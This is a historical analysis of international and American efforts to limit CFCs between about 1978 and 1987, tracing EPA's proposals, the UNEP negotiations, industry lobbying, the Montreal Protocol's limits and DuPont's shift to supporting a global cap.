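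The ban may have helped some other uses by keeping CFCs cheap. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the collapse of aerosol demand left American producers with too much capacity and unable to raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had to offer large customers substantial discounts. A producer with idle plants gains from any sale that covers the cost of making the gas, and low prices give foam manufacturers less reason to recover CFCs or try another blowing agent.

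This shows that low prices were possible and that sellers were competing for customers, but not that buyers used more CFC as a result. The price did not fall in real terms; at most, it stayed level. Maxwell and Briscoe also note that CFCs made up only a small percentage of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner, so a higher price would have discouraged few buyers. Foam makers may have been more sensitive to price.

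Comparing countries gives little support to the price explanation. If spare capacity after the ban had been the main cause, other uses should have grown fastest in the United States. EPA's estimates imply that they grew by 24% there between 1974 and 1985, and by roughly 65% in the rest of the surveyed world. If the OECD's figure for the aerosol share is used instead, the two rates are nearly equal. Europe also had idle plants, so low prices may still have contributed, but most of the growth would probably have happened without the ban.

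### EPA's 1980 proposal

The American agencies knew in 1978 that other CFC uses mattered, and were already holding hearings on them. In its final aerosol rule, which is in the Reagan Library folder, the FDA announced that it and the EPA would consider controls on non-propellant emissions.

Congress had also given EPA a broader power in the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The agency's administrator had to propose controls on any substance that, in his judgment, "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and thereby endanger health or welfare. He had to consider feasibility and cost, but did not need to find that harm had already occurred.

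On 15 April 1980, EPA's deputy administrator told a meeting of governments in Oslo that the United States would propose to hold CFC production at its 1979 level. *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (Blum, 1980) gives that level as about 551 million pounds, or 250,000 tonnes. Blum cited the National Academy of Sciences' 1979 forecast of ozone loss. Canada agreed to consider a similar step. Blum said that no country could solve the problem alone, however severe its measures, and called for parallel action by all producing nations.

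A production limit would have covered the uses that the aerosol ban left out, so growth in one use would have required a cut in another once output reached the limit. It would not have had to restrict output immediately. Blum's figure probably covers more than CFC-11 and CFC-12, because her world total for 1977 is well above the manufacturers' figure for those two gases. If it included CFC-113, American output in 1985 was about 16% over the proposed limit.

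The formal notice followed on 7 October 1980 as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a preliminary step in which an agency describes what it is considering and asks for comments. EPA said it aimed to freeze emissions at their current level. It considered requiring particular equipment and practices in each industry or using market-based controls, such as permits that companies could trade.

### The industry alliance and the retreat

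DuPont and other producers responded by forming the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy with companies that used CFCs. CCAC's *Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy*, a profile of the group under its later name, dates its founding to 1980. Johnson Wax had been able to drop CFCs from its sprays and advertise the fact, but a refrigerator manufacturer had no affordable substitute and so had good reason to side with its supplier.

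The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported remarks by Kevin Fay, who later directed the Alliance, on the group's early view of the science: "in 1980 we believed that rigorous scientific analysis would eventually disprove" the ozone theory. In *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview published by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an NRDC staff member accuses the Alliance of trying to frighten everyone whose job depended on air conditioning or aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe, citing DuPont, describe EPA's plan as a step towards an eventual ban on CFCs, though EPA's stated aim was a freeze.

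It is hard to tell how much the lobbying accomplished, because other factors also worked against wider regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe think an industry lobby was no longer necessary, since public and media interest had faded once CFCs were out of spray cans. The Reagan administration, which took office three months after the notice, had little sympathy for further rules. EPA neither issued a rule nor withdrew the notice.

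The Academy did not lower its estimate of ozone loss until 1982, so falling forecasts cannot explain the first year of delay, though they later made inaction easier to defend. The lower estimates assumed constant emissions, but production began to climb again in 1983. EPA later wrote that if CFC use and other gases kept growing at past rates, models projected substantial ozone loss by the middle of the 21st century.

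In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued EPA. It argued that the 1980 notice amounted to a finding that CFCs threatened the stratosphere, so EPA had to regulate promptly or formally withdraw the notice. The two sides settled in 1985, so no court decided whether the notice was a finding. The Alliance joined them in the settlement motion, and EPA agreed to propose a decision by 1 May 1987 and make it final by 1 November.

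In January 1986 EPA replaced the notice with a Stratospheric Ozone Protection Plan, which combined more research with an evaluation of domestic rules alongside the treaty talks. The parties later extended the deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988. EPA proposed limits on CFC production in December 1987, after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol. The limits were to take effect only if the United States ratified the Protocol and the Protocol entered into force.

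## UNEP's 1977 World Plan of Action and its coordinating committee

UNEP set up a committee in 1977 to coordinate research under the World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, which contained no limits on CFCs. In November 1980, a month after EPA published its notice on CFC production, the committee met in Bilthoven, the Netherlands. It recognised that growth in other uses of CFCs could offset the aerosol cuts within a few years, but it had no power to prevent this. Governments discussed limits at separate meetings without agreeing on a figure, and they had no forum for negotiating a treaty until UNEP created one in 1981.

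### The Washington meeting and the plan

In April 1976, UNEP's Governing Council, the group of governments that directs the programme, requested a meeting on the ozone layer. This was five months before the National Academy of Sciences published its first forecast. The Council wanted a review of the subject, a list of current research and an agreed division of labour. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, prepared an 80-page survey of the science. According to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, representatives of 32 countries met in Washington from 1 to 9 March 1977 and adopted the World Plan. The European Community also sent a delegation.

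Biswas's *The Ozone Layer* (1979), the proceedings of the meeting, lists the participants. Seventeen of the 32 countries sent only staff from their embassies or UN missions, and Japan, a large CFC producer, is not on the list. CFC manufacturers were well represented. West Germany's delegation included a chemist from Hoechst, and Britain's included the manager of ICI's environmental section. An employee of the American producer Pennwalt represented the International Chamber of Commerce.

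UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981), a reissue of the original text, lists 21 research tasks and puts UN agencies in charge of most of them. WMO was responsible for all seven tasks on the ozone layer itself, such as monitoring ozone, measuring reaction rates and building better models. Twelve more tasks concerned the effects of ozone loss. For example, the World Health Organization was to improve skin cancer statistics, and the Food and Agriculture Organization was to study crops and plankton. The last two tasks were economic. UNEP was to collect data on production and emissions with help from the OECD and others, and the UN's economic and social department was to develop better ways to compare the costs and benefits of controls.

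The agencies coordinated this work, but countries did much of it and paid for their own share. The plan set no limit on producing, using or releasing CFCs, and did not recommend that governments set one. It described continued emissions at or above the 1973 level as "a matter of concern", but went no further than proposing to study what limits would cost and achieve.

### The meetings on regulation

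EPA wanted governments to discuss limits as well. In late 1976, in *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, an EPA official announced a meeting in Washington from 26 to 28 April 1977 "to explore together the necessity for effective regulatory action". The official also suggested exploring a convention on activities that harm the upper atmosphere, more than four years before UNEP began work on one. No common limit followed the April meeting, and in May the American agencies proposed their own ban.

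Fourteen countries, including the host, West Germany, met in Munich from 6 to 8 December 1978. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union took part. The conference unanimously recommended a significant reduction in CFC releases, but the commitment was weak. According to the text that the European Commission reproduced, governments and industry should "work towards the goal" of reducing releases in the next few years, compared with 1975. The recommendation set no percentage or deadline and did not call for a ban on any product. Releases of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had already fallen by 15% since 1975, from about 688,000 to 583,000 tonnes a year, according to the manufacturers' figures.

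According to another clause, "decisive reductions" would be necessary "in the light of new and convincing scientific evidence". Governments on both sides of the argument could accept this wording, because it could mean either that such evidence had already arrived or that decisive reductions should wait until it did.

Much of the wording of the Munich recommendations came from the European Community. Several passages repeat its Council's resolution of May 1978 almost exactly, but the resolution's freeze on production capacity is missing, as is the American ban on most CFC sprays. The Community's member states had agreed on the first day of the conference to seek a precautionary reduction, aimed mainly at aerosols, and were confident that other countries would act too.

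### Who sat on the committee

The Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer brought together UN agencies, non-governmental organisations working on the plan, and countries with major research programmes. It first met in Geneva in November 1977 and then once a year until October 1981. The sixth session did not take place until April 1983 (UNEP, *Report of the Sixth Session*, 1983). Between sessions UNEP published a research bulletin, at first twice a year and later annually.

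Eleven countries attended in 1979 and eleven in 1980, all industrialised. They included the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Sweden and Denmark came in 1980, when Canada and Australia sent papers but no delegates.

Industry had its own seat at the Bilthoven meeting. UNEP's *Report of the Fourth Session* (1980) lists Gordon Diprose of ICI and a DuPont scientist named McCarthy as representatives of the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The Hoechst chemist again sat with the West German delegation. The association also contributed research, and by late 1979 four stations in its programme had monitored CFCs in the air for 18 months to establish how long the gases last.

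Members submitted papers on their own research. In Bilthoven, three working groups then reported on different parts of the problem, and the full committee adopted an assessment by consensus. The committee sent its recommendations to UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, who reported them to the Governing Council.

### What the committee concluded

In 1978 and 1979, the committee forecast an eventual ozone loss of 15%. In 1980, it lowered the forecast to about 10%. Its 1981 range was 5 to 10%, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1982)307* (1982). The forecast fell in 1980 mainly because chemists had revised their estimate of the speed of the reaction between hydroxyl and nitric acid. This reduced the predicted loss in the lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. The predicted loss at an altitude of about 40 km hardly changed, remaining at about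 40%.

Testing these forecasts against observations was difficult. In 1980 the committee reported that some ground instruments differed from the standard ones by more than 7%. About two-thirds of the stations lay between 30 and 60 degrees north, and about a third of all stations did not report regularly to the world data centre in Toronto. Ozone also varied naturally. The network had recorded a 5% rise between 1965 and 1970 and a 2% fall over the next three years.

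In 1979 the committee thought satellites might eventually detect a trend of 1.5 to 3%, but only with at least ten years of carefully checked data. A government that wanted to measure a loss before acting would therefore have had to wait until about 1990. The Ozone Trends Panel reported such a loss slightly before then, in March 1988.

The committee gave some policy advice. In 1978 it told policy makers to take "such action as may be deemed appropriate at this time", which did not commit them to any specific measure. A year later, with the manufacturers' association present, it called for prompt implementation of the Munich recommendations and encouraged governments to make "as large a reduction as seems possible", according to UNEP's January 1980 bulletin. But its detailed recommendations, including all 25 made in Bilthoven, concerned research and monitoring.

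### How companies and governments reported

The Munich conference had asked all governments to give UNEP yearly figures for their production and main uses of CFC-11 and CFC-12. By November 1979, UNEP had a table with entries for 57 countries, but none for the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Canada or the Soviet Union. Only Australia and South Africa had supplied figures for their own output, and Japan's entry came from an unofficial study. Together these three countries made less than a tenth of the world total. UNEP published the replies without analysing them, because it thought any analysis of so little information would be misleading.

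The committee relied on the companies instead. An accounting firm, Alexander Grant and Company, compiled figures sent by twenty producers. For Eastern Europe, the compilers took published Soviet output for 1968–75, multiplied it by 1.15 to include other communist countries, and extrapolated to 1978. They then calculated emissions by a method that McCarthy of DuPont, apparently the same man who attended in Bilthoven, had published with two colleagues.

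The committee estimated that these production totals were accurate to within 5%. In 1980 it raised the 1978 figure from 709,100 to 735,300 tonnes, which reduced the fall since 1974 from 17% to 14%. Depending on the regulated industry for basic data was awkward, but most producing countries' governments had not provided an alternative. According to UNEP, a speaker at a 1986 workshop still complained about governments' limited response to requests for CFC data.

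Reports on national measures were equally uneven. In the 1979 table, Sweden stated that its ban had been in force since 1 July, which supports the date EPA gave rather than the one in the consultants' study. New Zealand's aerosol use had fallen by almost half in three years, and Hungary said it intended to phase out CFCs.

Denmark told the committee in 1980 that it was planning a list of permitted propellants and solvents. It feared that companies might replace CFCs with something harmful to health if it only banned CFCs. The European Commission sent the 1981 session its proposal to consolidate the Community's aerosol cut and capacity cap. Governments and the Commission chose what to send, and the World Plan had no procedure for checking it.

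### The Governing Council's decisions of 1980 and 1981

On 29 April 1980, two weeks after the Oslo meeting at which EPA announced its proposed production limit, the Governing Council went further than the World Plan. In its decision, which UNEP (1981) reprinted for the committee, the Council recognised that "preventive measures are required on a global scale". It recommended significantly reducing CFC use, especially in countries that used a lot of CFC-11 and CFC-12, and not increasing capacity to produce those two gases.

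The capacity recommendation matched what the European Community had decided a month earlier, so Community members did not have to do anything more to comply. The decision was only a recommendation and gave no figure for the reductions in use. It also invited Tolba to consider ways to speed up international cooperation.

When the committee discussed the decision in Bilthoven, the European Community's representative suggested confining the discussion to scientific matters. The committee nevertheless endorsed the decision and recommended it to policy makers.

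According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1981)734* (1981), the Governing Council adopted a further decision on the ozone layer in Nairobi a year later, sponsored by the Community's member states. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1982) dates the decision to 26 May 1981. The decision led to a working group to draft a global framework convention, and the group first met in Stockholm in January 1982.

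The sponsors included Britain and France, which had refused to ban CFC sprays. They could back international cooperation without accepting the American approach because a framework convention need not limit CFCs.

### Shared facts or a reason to wait

Helfenstein's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* (2021) describes the World Plan as the first step in the international response that led to the Vienna Convention. UNEP's *CCOL V Contribution to the Ad Hoc Working Group* records that the committee sent its 1981 report to the working group negotiating the convention. According to UNEP, the negotiators agreed at a later session to use the committee's next assessment as the "scientific basis" for the draft convention. Because American, British and Soviet experts had been working on common assessments with employees of the CFC companies, the negotiators did not have to begin by choosing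 between rival national reports.

Confidence in the shared forecast varied. The British report presented in 1979 concluded that the uncertainties had grown since 1976, whereas the American one concluded that better models and measurements had reduced them. In 1980 the committee described opinions on the models as ranging from high confidence to strong reservations, and expected such differences to persist. The predicted ozone loss was also falling, so by the time treaty talks began, the forecast gave governments less reason to act than it had in 1979.

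The committee probably made it easier for governments to defend postponing limits, but there is little sign that it caused any government to delay. The Community tried to keep the Bilthoven discussion to science, and the World Plan gave economic questions a small place, which is consistent with the view that the research programme gave governments an excuse. However, the British government had already made its decision depend on further research in December 1976, three months before the plan existed. The United States, Canada and Norway took part in the same programme and still banned most CFC sprays.

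Not everyone involved in the programme thought that limits should wait for proof. Opening the Bilthoven session, the Dutch environment minister, Ginjaar, said it was unrealistic to expect indisputable evidence of ozone loss soon, and that governments should ask scientists to assess the risk instead. The Netherlands itself still had only warning labels on its CFC spray cans.

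## Why the treaty talks stalled and how they restarted

UNEP's working group on an ozone convention began its talks in January 1982 with a draft by Finland, Norway and Sweden. It held four sessions in three years, and experts from 50 countries attended at least one, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985). They agreed on nearly all of a general convention but not on limits for CFCs, because the two main groups of industrial countries each wanted the whole world to adopt its own existing policy.

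### An aerosol ban or a capacity cap

In October 1984 Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States submitted a joint draft protocol. They and their allies became known as the Toronto Group, after an informal meeting Canada had hosted, as Haas notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work* (1984) gives the draft's target as an 80% cut in CFC emissions within four years. This probably means emissions from spray cans, because one expert said his country had already exceeded the required rate without ill effects, and no country had cut its total CFC use by close to 80%.

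The American expert argued for the draft in January 1985. Propellants were among the least essential uses of CFCs, and worries about flammable substitutes had proved unfounded. Cutting this use would protect the ozone layer while research continued. Waiting was risky because recent models suggested that ozone could fall suddenly once chlorine passed a critical concentration, and no short-term action would reverse the fall. The draft also gave governments several ways to comply, partly to reward those that had acted early.

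The European Community proposed a worldwide version of its own cap on production capacity. Its expert argued that a cap would keep chlorine below the critical concentration because it covered every use. The American expert objected that the cap was so far above current output that irreparable damage might occur before it limited production. Once output reached the cap, countries would have to cut uses that were harder to replace than propellants. A cap would also freeze market shares, which would disadvantage developing countries.

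Both criticisms were sound, and neither side offered to give up much. Aerosols accounted for only about 5% of American use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, so a worldwide ban would have required almost nothing of the United States, but the Community would have lost more than half of its home sales of the two gases. Under the cap, European factories could have raised their output by about half. American companies had recently given up about 30% of their capacity, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), and a freeze might have prevented them from rebuilding it. The cap would have restricted the Toronto Group little at first, but once demand reached it, the group's members would have had no aerosol market left to cut.

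Commercial suspicion made compromise harder. Rowlands points out that American companies had more experience with alternative propellants, so a worldwide ban could have opened export markets to them. Some Europeans saw the campaign as an attempt to capture those markets.

Other experts saw no need for a protocol. Forecasts of ozone loss had fallen sharply by October 1984, and some experts stressed that any loss was uncertain. An American study had found that substitutes for CFC propellants saved a good deal of money, and one expert used this finding against the American proposal, suggesting that the market might reduce CFC use without a treaty. Others replied that markets did not work so automatically and differed between countries. CFC use in European aerosols supports their reply, since it had stopped falling in 1982 even though the cheaper propellants were still available.

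### What the Vienna Convention provided

The negotiators had separated the general convention from the protocol, so they could finish the convention while they were deadlocked over the draft protocol. The convention was nearly complete when governments met in Vienna in March 1985. They adopted it and left the limits on CFCs for later.

The remaining disputes over the convention were mostly about legal questions that did not affect how much CFC a factory could make. The Community, for example, wanted to be able to join even if none of its member states did, while the United States insisted that at least one member state join too.

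The convention required its parties to cooperate in research and share information, and it gave them a procedure for adopting protocols. In September 1985 President Reagan asked the Senate to approve the convention. He wrote in his message, which is in the Reagan Library folder, that it could serve as a framework for joint rules that "might in the future be considered necessary". UNEP arranged workshops on the economics of CFC controls to prepare for further talks on limits.

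### The ozone hole and what was known of its cause

Two months after the Vienna conference, the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each southern spring. By 1987 the loss amounted to 40 to 50% of the ozone overhead. In the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, the chemist Sherwood Rowland said "the hole changed everything" because it convinced governments that there was a problem.

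Negotiators were more cautious in their official work. In September 1986 Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, advised them not to let the ozone hole influence their approach to a protocol. He wanted researchers to study it for one or two years and governments to review their policies afterwards. A White House background paper of May 1987 still described the cause as "not established". According to the paper, the observations could be consistent with damage by man-made chlorine but did not prove it. The paper is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a folder of documents for a cabinet-level meeting.

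When governments signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, most scientists already blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, the Los Angeles Times reported, but the cause had not been proven. In October, after an expedition to investigate the hole, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress, in testimony quoted by Haas, that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial chlorine gases were largely responsible. The Ozone Trends Panel's report followed in March 1988.

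The Antarctic ozone hole alone does not explain why the talks restarted, since governments were still deadlocked a year after its discovery. But it weakened the argument for waiting, which relied on models that had failed to predict the hole.

### The court deadline and the Rome workshop

The Natural Resources Defense Council's lawsuit also put pressure on the American government. EPA now had until 1 December 1987 to propose a decision on further CFC rules. The agency could still decide against limits, but the White House paper noted that the Clean Air Act set a low threshold for action, so new limits were a real possibility.

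The United States used only 27% of the world's CFCs, and rules there alone would have put American companies at a disadvantage without protecting the ozone layer. The paper lists avoiding that disadvantage as an important reason to seek an early treaty. Officials who disliked regulation therefore had a reason to support one, because the alternative might be domestic regulation alone.

The first UNEP workshop, held in Rome from 26 to 30 May 1986, made little progress on policy. Its 75 participants repeated the 1985 positions: the Toronto Group asked for an aerosol ban and the Europeans for a production cap. Rowlands quotes a description of the meeting as "a grave disappointment, characterised by bad temper and disagreement".

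### From end uses to total emissions at Leesburg

The second workshop met in Leesburg, Virginia, from 8 to 12 September 1986. Richard Benedick, who chaired it, described the earlier deadlock as two blocs telling each other, "I've done this to protect the ozone layer, why don't you do the same?" Because the participants had no mandate to negotiate, they could discuss other possibilities more easily.

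Several papers gave them reason to abandon both proposals. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute modelled how much chlorine the atmosphere would eventually contain if each policy continued until 2075. He assumed that producers could redirect CFCs from banned uses to permitted ones.

| Policy | Chlorine (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| No controls | 14 |
| Limits on particular uses, such as an aerosol ban | 12–14 |
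| Production cap at existing capacity | 11 |
| Production held at its 1984 level | 7 |

Mintzer concluded that neither the aerosol ban nor the capacity cap was adequate. His assumption underrates the aerosol ban, since American foam and refrigerator makers had not taken up all the CFCs that spray cans no longer used. Guy Brasseur's calculations for the European Commission were more favourable to combining the two policies. Adding an aerosol ban to a capacity cap lowered his predicted ozone loss in 2100 from 4% to 3%.

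To resolve the dispute, Canadian officials proposed that governments set a limit on world CFC emissions, divide it among countries by population and national income, and review it every three to five years. Each country could choose which uses to cut. Several experts liked the idea, but others worried about its effects on trade or preferred the Community's approach.

The Canadian plan did not become the treaty, but the discussion had moved from particular products to the total amount of CFCs. This made scientific sense, because a chlorine atom from a refrigerator destroys as much ozone as one from a hair spray. It also suited both sides better, because the Toronto Group could obtain a limit low enough to reduce emissions and the Europeans could choose their own cuts. According to Rowlands, the European delegations were delighted.

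Ingrid Kokeritz, a Swedish official, proposed measuring each country's share by its "net use", meaning its production plus imports minus exports, and the idea lasted. Some experts thought she wanted to regulate particular uses, and someone suggested the word "consumption" instead. Benedick noted growing interest in an interim protocol with early reviews, so that governments could act before they agreed on how much ozone loss was tolerable.

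### The American call for deep cuts and the opposition to it

On 28 November 1986 the State Department approved objectives that went far beyond an aerosol ban. The United States would seek an early freeze on emissions of the most damaging CFCs and halons, followed by cuts that could reach 95%. The schedule could change after regular reviews of the science, technology and economics. By then the main American industry group had also accepted the idea of a global limit. Formal talks resumed in Geneva on 1 December, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), and continued in February and April 1987.

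At the end of April the chairman circulated a text that would freeze consumption or production at the 1986 level, cut it by 20%, and then possibly cut it by another 30%. Several American cabinet agencies then asked for a review of their government's position. Some wanted the 20% cut to take effect only if the parties voted for it after a scientific review in 1990. The agencies also disagreed about whether to schedule the 30% cut.

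Some scientific evidence supported caution. The White House paper reported that measured ozone above 35 km was as much as 30 to 50% higher than the models calculated. Ground stations showed no trend in total ozone. Satellites showed a decline, but instrument drift or a volcanic eruption might explain it. The paper also said that people could reduce their skin cancer risk by changing their behaviour.

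The President's Council of Economic Advisers nevertheless supported the emerging treaty. Using EPA's risk assessment, it calculated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. The benefits would be roughly 100 times the cost. The council argued that avoiding the sun instead would be a loss in itself, because people value being outdoors without extensive protection. The totals depend heavily on EPA's forecasts of CFC growth, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that even a large error would not have reversed the conclusion.

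By the same calculation, another 30% cut would prevent only 78,700 more deaths. This helps explain why the agencies fought mainly over the later cuts. On the day of the meeting, the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality circulated a memorandum calling any change in the American position "inappropriate" at such a late stage. The opponents do not seem to have won, since the Los Angeles Times reported that the United States had asked for a 95% cut by the end of the century.

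### Britain, France and the definition of consumption

The Community's position changed little until the summer of 1987, when Britain and France relented. Rowlands thinks economics probably played a large part in the British decision, because the government softened its position only after ICI dropped its total opposition to further cuts. In France the producer Atochem had considerable influence, but the government's wish for a greener policy eventually outweighed its economic concerns. Officials also feared that the United States would restrict trade if the talks failed.

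The Community's procedures may have helped. According to Haas, the past, present and future chairs of its environment council formed a committee that prepared the Community's negotiating positions. The chair rotated every six months, and once Britain was no longer among the three, the committee could support stricter controls. But Britain could still block a decision in the full council, so the change in British policy was still necessary.

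One dispute over the design of the limits lasted until the final session. The Community wanted to limit production only, while the United States wanted to limit consumption. The difference mattered because the Community exported at least a third of its output. For example, if it made 90 tonnes, used 60 and exported 30, and then had to halve production, it could stop exporting and keep all 45 tonnes at home. Its own use would fall by only a quarter, while its foreign customers would lose all 30 tonnes. If it had to halve consumption instead, its own use would have to fall to 30 tonnes.

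Robert Reinstein, an American trade official, describes the solution in an oral history published by ADST, which records diplomats' recollections. He and a friend at the European Commission agreed over dinner that the only workable compromise was to limit both. Neither had authority to propose it, so they asked a Swedish delegate, probably Kokeritz, to do so. European governments accepted it fairly easily, but Reinstein had to overcome EPA's objections during the final session in Montreal. This is one participant's memory, though the White House paper confirms that American officials preferred a consumption limit and expected to compromise.

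### What a uniform 50% cut required of each side

A uniform percentage cut was easier for countries that still had CFC spray cans. Suppose a bloc and a country each use 100 tonnes of CFCs and must halve that. The bloc puts 60 tonnes into spray cans, so it can cut these to 10 tonnes without reducing its use in refrigerators, foam and solvents. The country has already banned CFC propellants and puts only 4 tonnes into exempt sprays. Even if it eliminates those, it must cut 46 of its other 96 tonnes, or 48%, from uses where CFCs are harder to replace.

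The United States closely resembled the country in this example. It used about 218,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1985, only 8,000 of them in aerosols, according to the White House paper. To halve that total, it would have had to cut 109,000 tonnes, at least 101,000 of them from other uses.

The Community resembled the bloc less than it once had. By 1984 aerosols accounted for only slightly more than half of its CFC-11 and CFC-12 use, and a smaller share if CFC-113 is included. Rowlands suggests that the Europeans could make the whole reduction in spray cans, but he relies partly on the much higher 1976 share. By 1986 an aerosol ban would have achieved most of a 50% cut in the Community, but the rest would have had to come from other uses.

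The choice of base year was just as important. The Canadian plan would initially have used 1974, the year of peak production, which would have given countries credit for their bans. American production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had already fallen by about 42% since then, so a 50% cut from the 1974 level would have required a further reduction of only about 13% from the 1985 level. Some people in the American debate wanted all countries to stop using CFCs in non-essential aerosols first and then make equal percentage cuts, but others thought countries without bans would never accept this. The Protocol uses 1986 as its base year, so earlier reductions earned no credit.

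### The Montreal limits

The main schedule covers five CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each can destroy. The *Montreal Protocol* applies the limits to periods of twelve months, the first of which began six months after the treaty entered into force:

- From July 1989, a party's consumption may not exceed its 1986 level.
- From July 1993, it may not exceed 80% of that level.
- From July 1998, it may not exceed 50%.

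Parallel limits on production were somewhat looser. Industrial countries could produce extra CFCs, eventually up to 15% of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council calculated that the real reduction would therefore be only 35%. This was correct for a producer that used the whole allowance, since its output would be 50% plus 15%, or 65%, of the 1986 level.

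Other concessions brought in countries with particular difficulties. Developing countries with low consumption per person could delay the controls for ten years. The Soviet Union could finish CFC plants it was already building. Japan, whose electronics industry depended on CFC-113, could keep using that solvent if it made larger cuts in other CFCs, because the limit applied to the weighted total.

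The treaty also settled the American agencies' argument about voting. The last cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, voted to stop it.

From 1990 the parties had to review the controls at least every four years, after receiving reports from expert panels. They could then tighten the limits on the listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. The consumption requirement addressed an American concern that developing countries might outvote the main users. Such a decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification.

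## Why DuPont came to support international limits

For the United States, the Montreal limits meant large cuts in refrigeration, foam and solvents, where CFCs were hardest to replace. DuPont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, had nevertheless supported a worldwide limit since September 1986. By the late 1970s it knew which chemicals might work as substitutes, but it stopped developing them around 1981, and in 1986 it was still about five years from selling them in volume. This record does not support the common explanation that DuPont already had substitutes to sell. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the treaty.

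### Candidates without a market

Candidate molecules were relatively easy to find. A substitute had to resemble a CFC closely enough to work in similar equipment, but with less chlorine or none, and chemists could achieve this by replacing chlorine with hydrogen. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. According to Dugoua, the first patents on such compounds date to the 1930s. But companies lacked equipment designed for these chemicals, cheap ways to make most of them in bulk, and evidence that they were safe to breathe.

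DuPont started looking for alternatives to CFCs in the mid-1970s. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts its spending at about $70 million in the second half of that decade. But in September 1987 a company spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that DuPont had spent $15 million on the search so far. The figures may cover different kinds of work, but neither source explains the difference.

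By the end of the programme, DuPont had identified several candidate substitutes. It reported in 1980 that they were environmentally acceptable and had the right physical properties for some CFC uses, but not all. Rowlands notes that studies for the EPA between 1978 and 1982 found potential substitutes for only a third of CFC applications.

Manufacturers stopped working on substitutes around 1981. They expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and the threat of further regulation was receding under the Reagan administration. Donald Strobach, director of DuPont's environmental division, whom Rowlands quotes, later said that even a good material was useless if nobody would buy it. The British producer ICI also stopped, although it had spent £5 million and patented some of the technology for HFC-134a, which later became the main replacement for CFC-12. Its chief executive told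 a parliamentary committee in 1988 that carrying on would have meant working in "a complete commercial vacuum".

DuPont was partly responsible for that vacuum. It had helped organise the industry alliance that fought EPA's 1980 plan to limit CFC production. Such a limit would eventually have given customers a reason to pay for substitutes.

### The 1986 change of position

Early in 1986 DuPont acknowledged at a meeting that it could make substitutes for refrigeration and other uses if it had enough incentive. In June two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to reassess the ozone problem in light of rising CFC production. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the scientists used models similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report and found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company's internal assessment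 was that output should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

DuPont let the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy state its position first. On 16 September, a few days after the Leesburg workshop, the Alliance's head, Richard Barnett, announced support for a "reasonable global limit" on the growth of CFCs. DuPont issued its own statement with a letter dated 26 September from Joseph Glas, director of its Freon division.

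Glas defended the company's earlier resistance to regulation. DuPont argued that waiting had been sensible while world output was below its 1974 peak and scientists seemed likely to settle the question soon. By 1986 output was back at the level of the mid-1970s, and it seemed that the main uncertainties could take decades to resolve. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current emissions. But all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times their current level, and nobody could say what rate of growth would be safe. DuPont therefore considered it prudent to limit worldwide emissions while research continued.

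DuPont had argued for delay since 1975 because of uncertainty, and it now supported a limit for the same reason. This was less of a change than it sounds, because a limit on emissions does not necessarily require cutting them.

On substitutes, DuPont wrote, "Neither the market-place nor regulatory policy, however, has provided the needed incentives". It thought that with incentives, companies could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years. They would need that time for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to customers' equipment. The estimate turned out to be about right, although a producer that wanted gentle limits had a motive to exaggerate the delay. DuPont introduced its first HFC refrigerant products under the Suva brand in 1991, according to ACHR News, a trade publication for the cooling industry.

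### From "no imminent hazard" to a phase-out

DuPont continued to oppose deep cuts during the treaty talks. EPA and environmental groups wanted to eliminate ozone-depleting chemicals within a decade, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. When governments adopted the Protocol in September 1987, DuPont spokeswoman Cathy Forte said mandatory cutbacks were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". She expected alternatives to take another five to seven years.

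Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont backed the treaty because it preferred a compromise among many governments to the stricter American rules it might otherwise face. Its support also depended on assurances from American officials that no provision would give European producers a competitive advantage.

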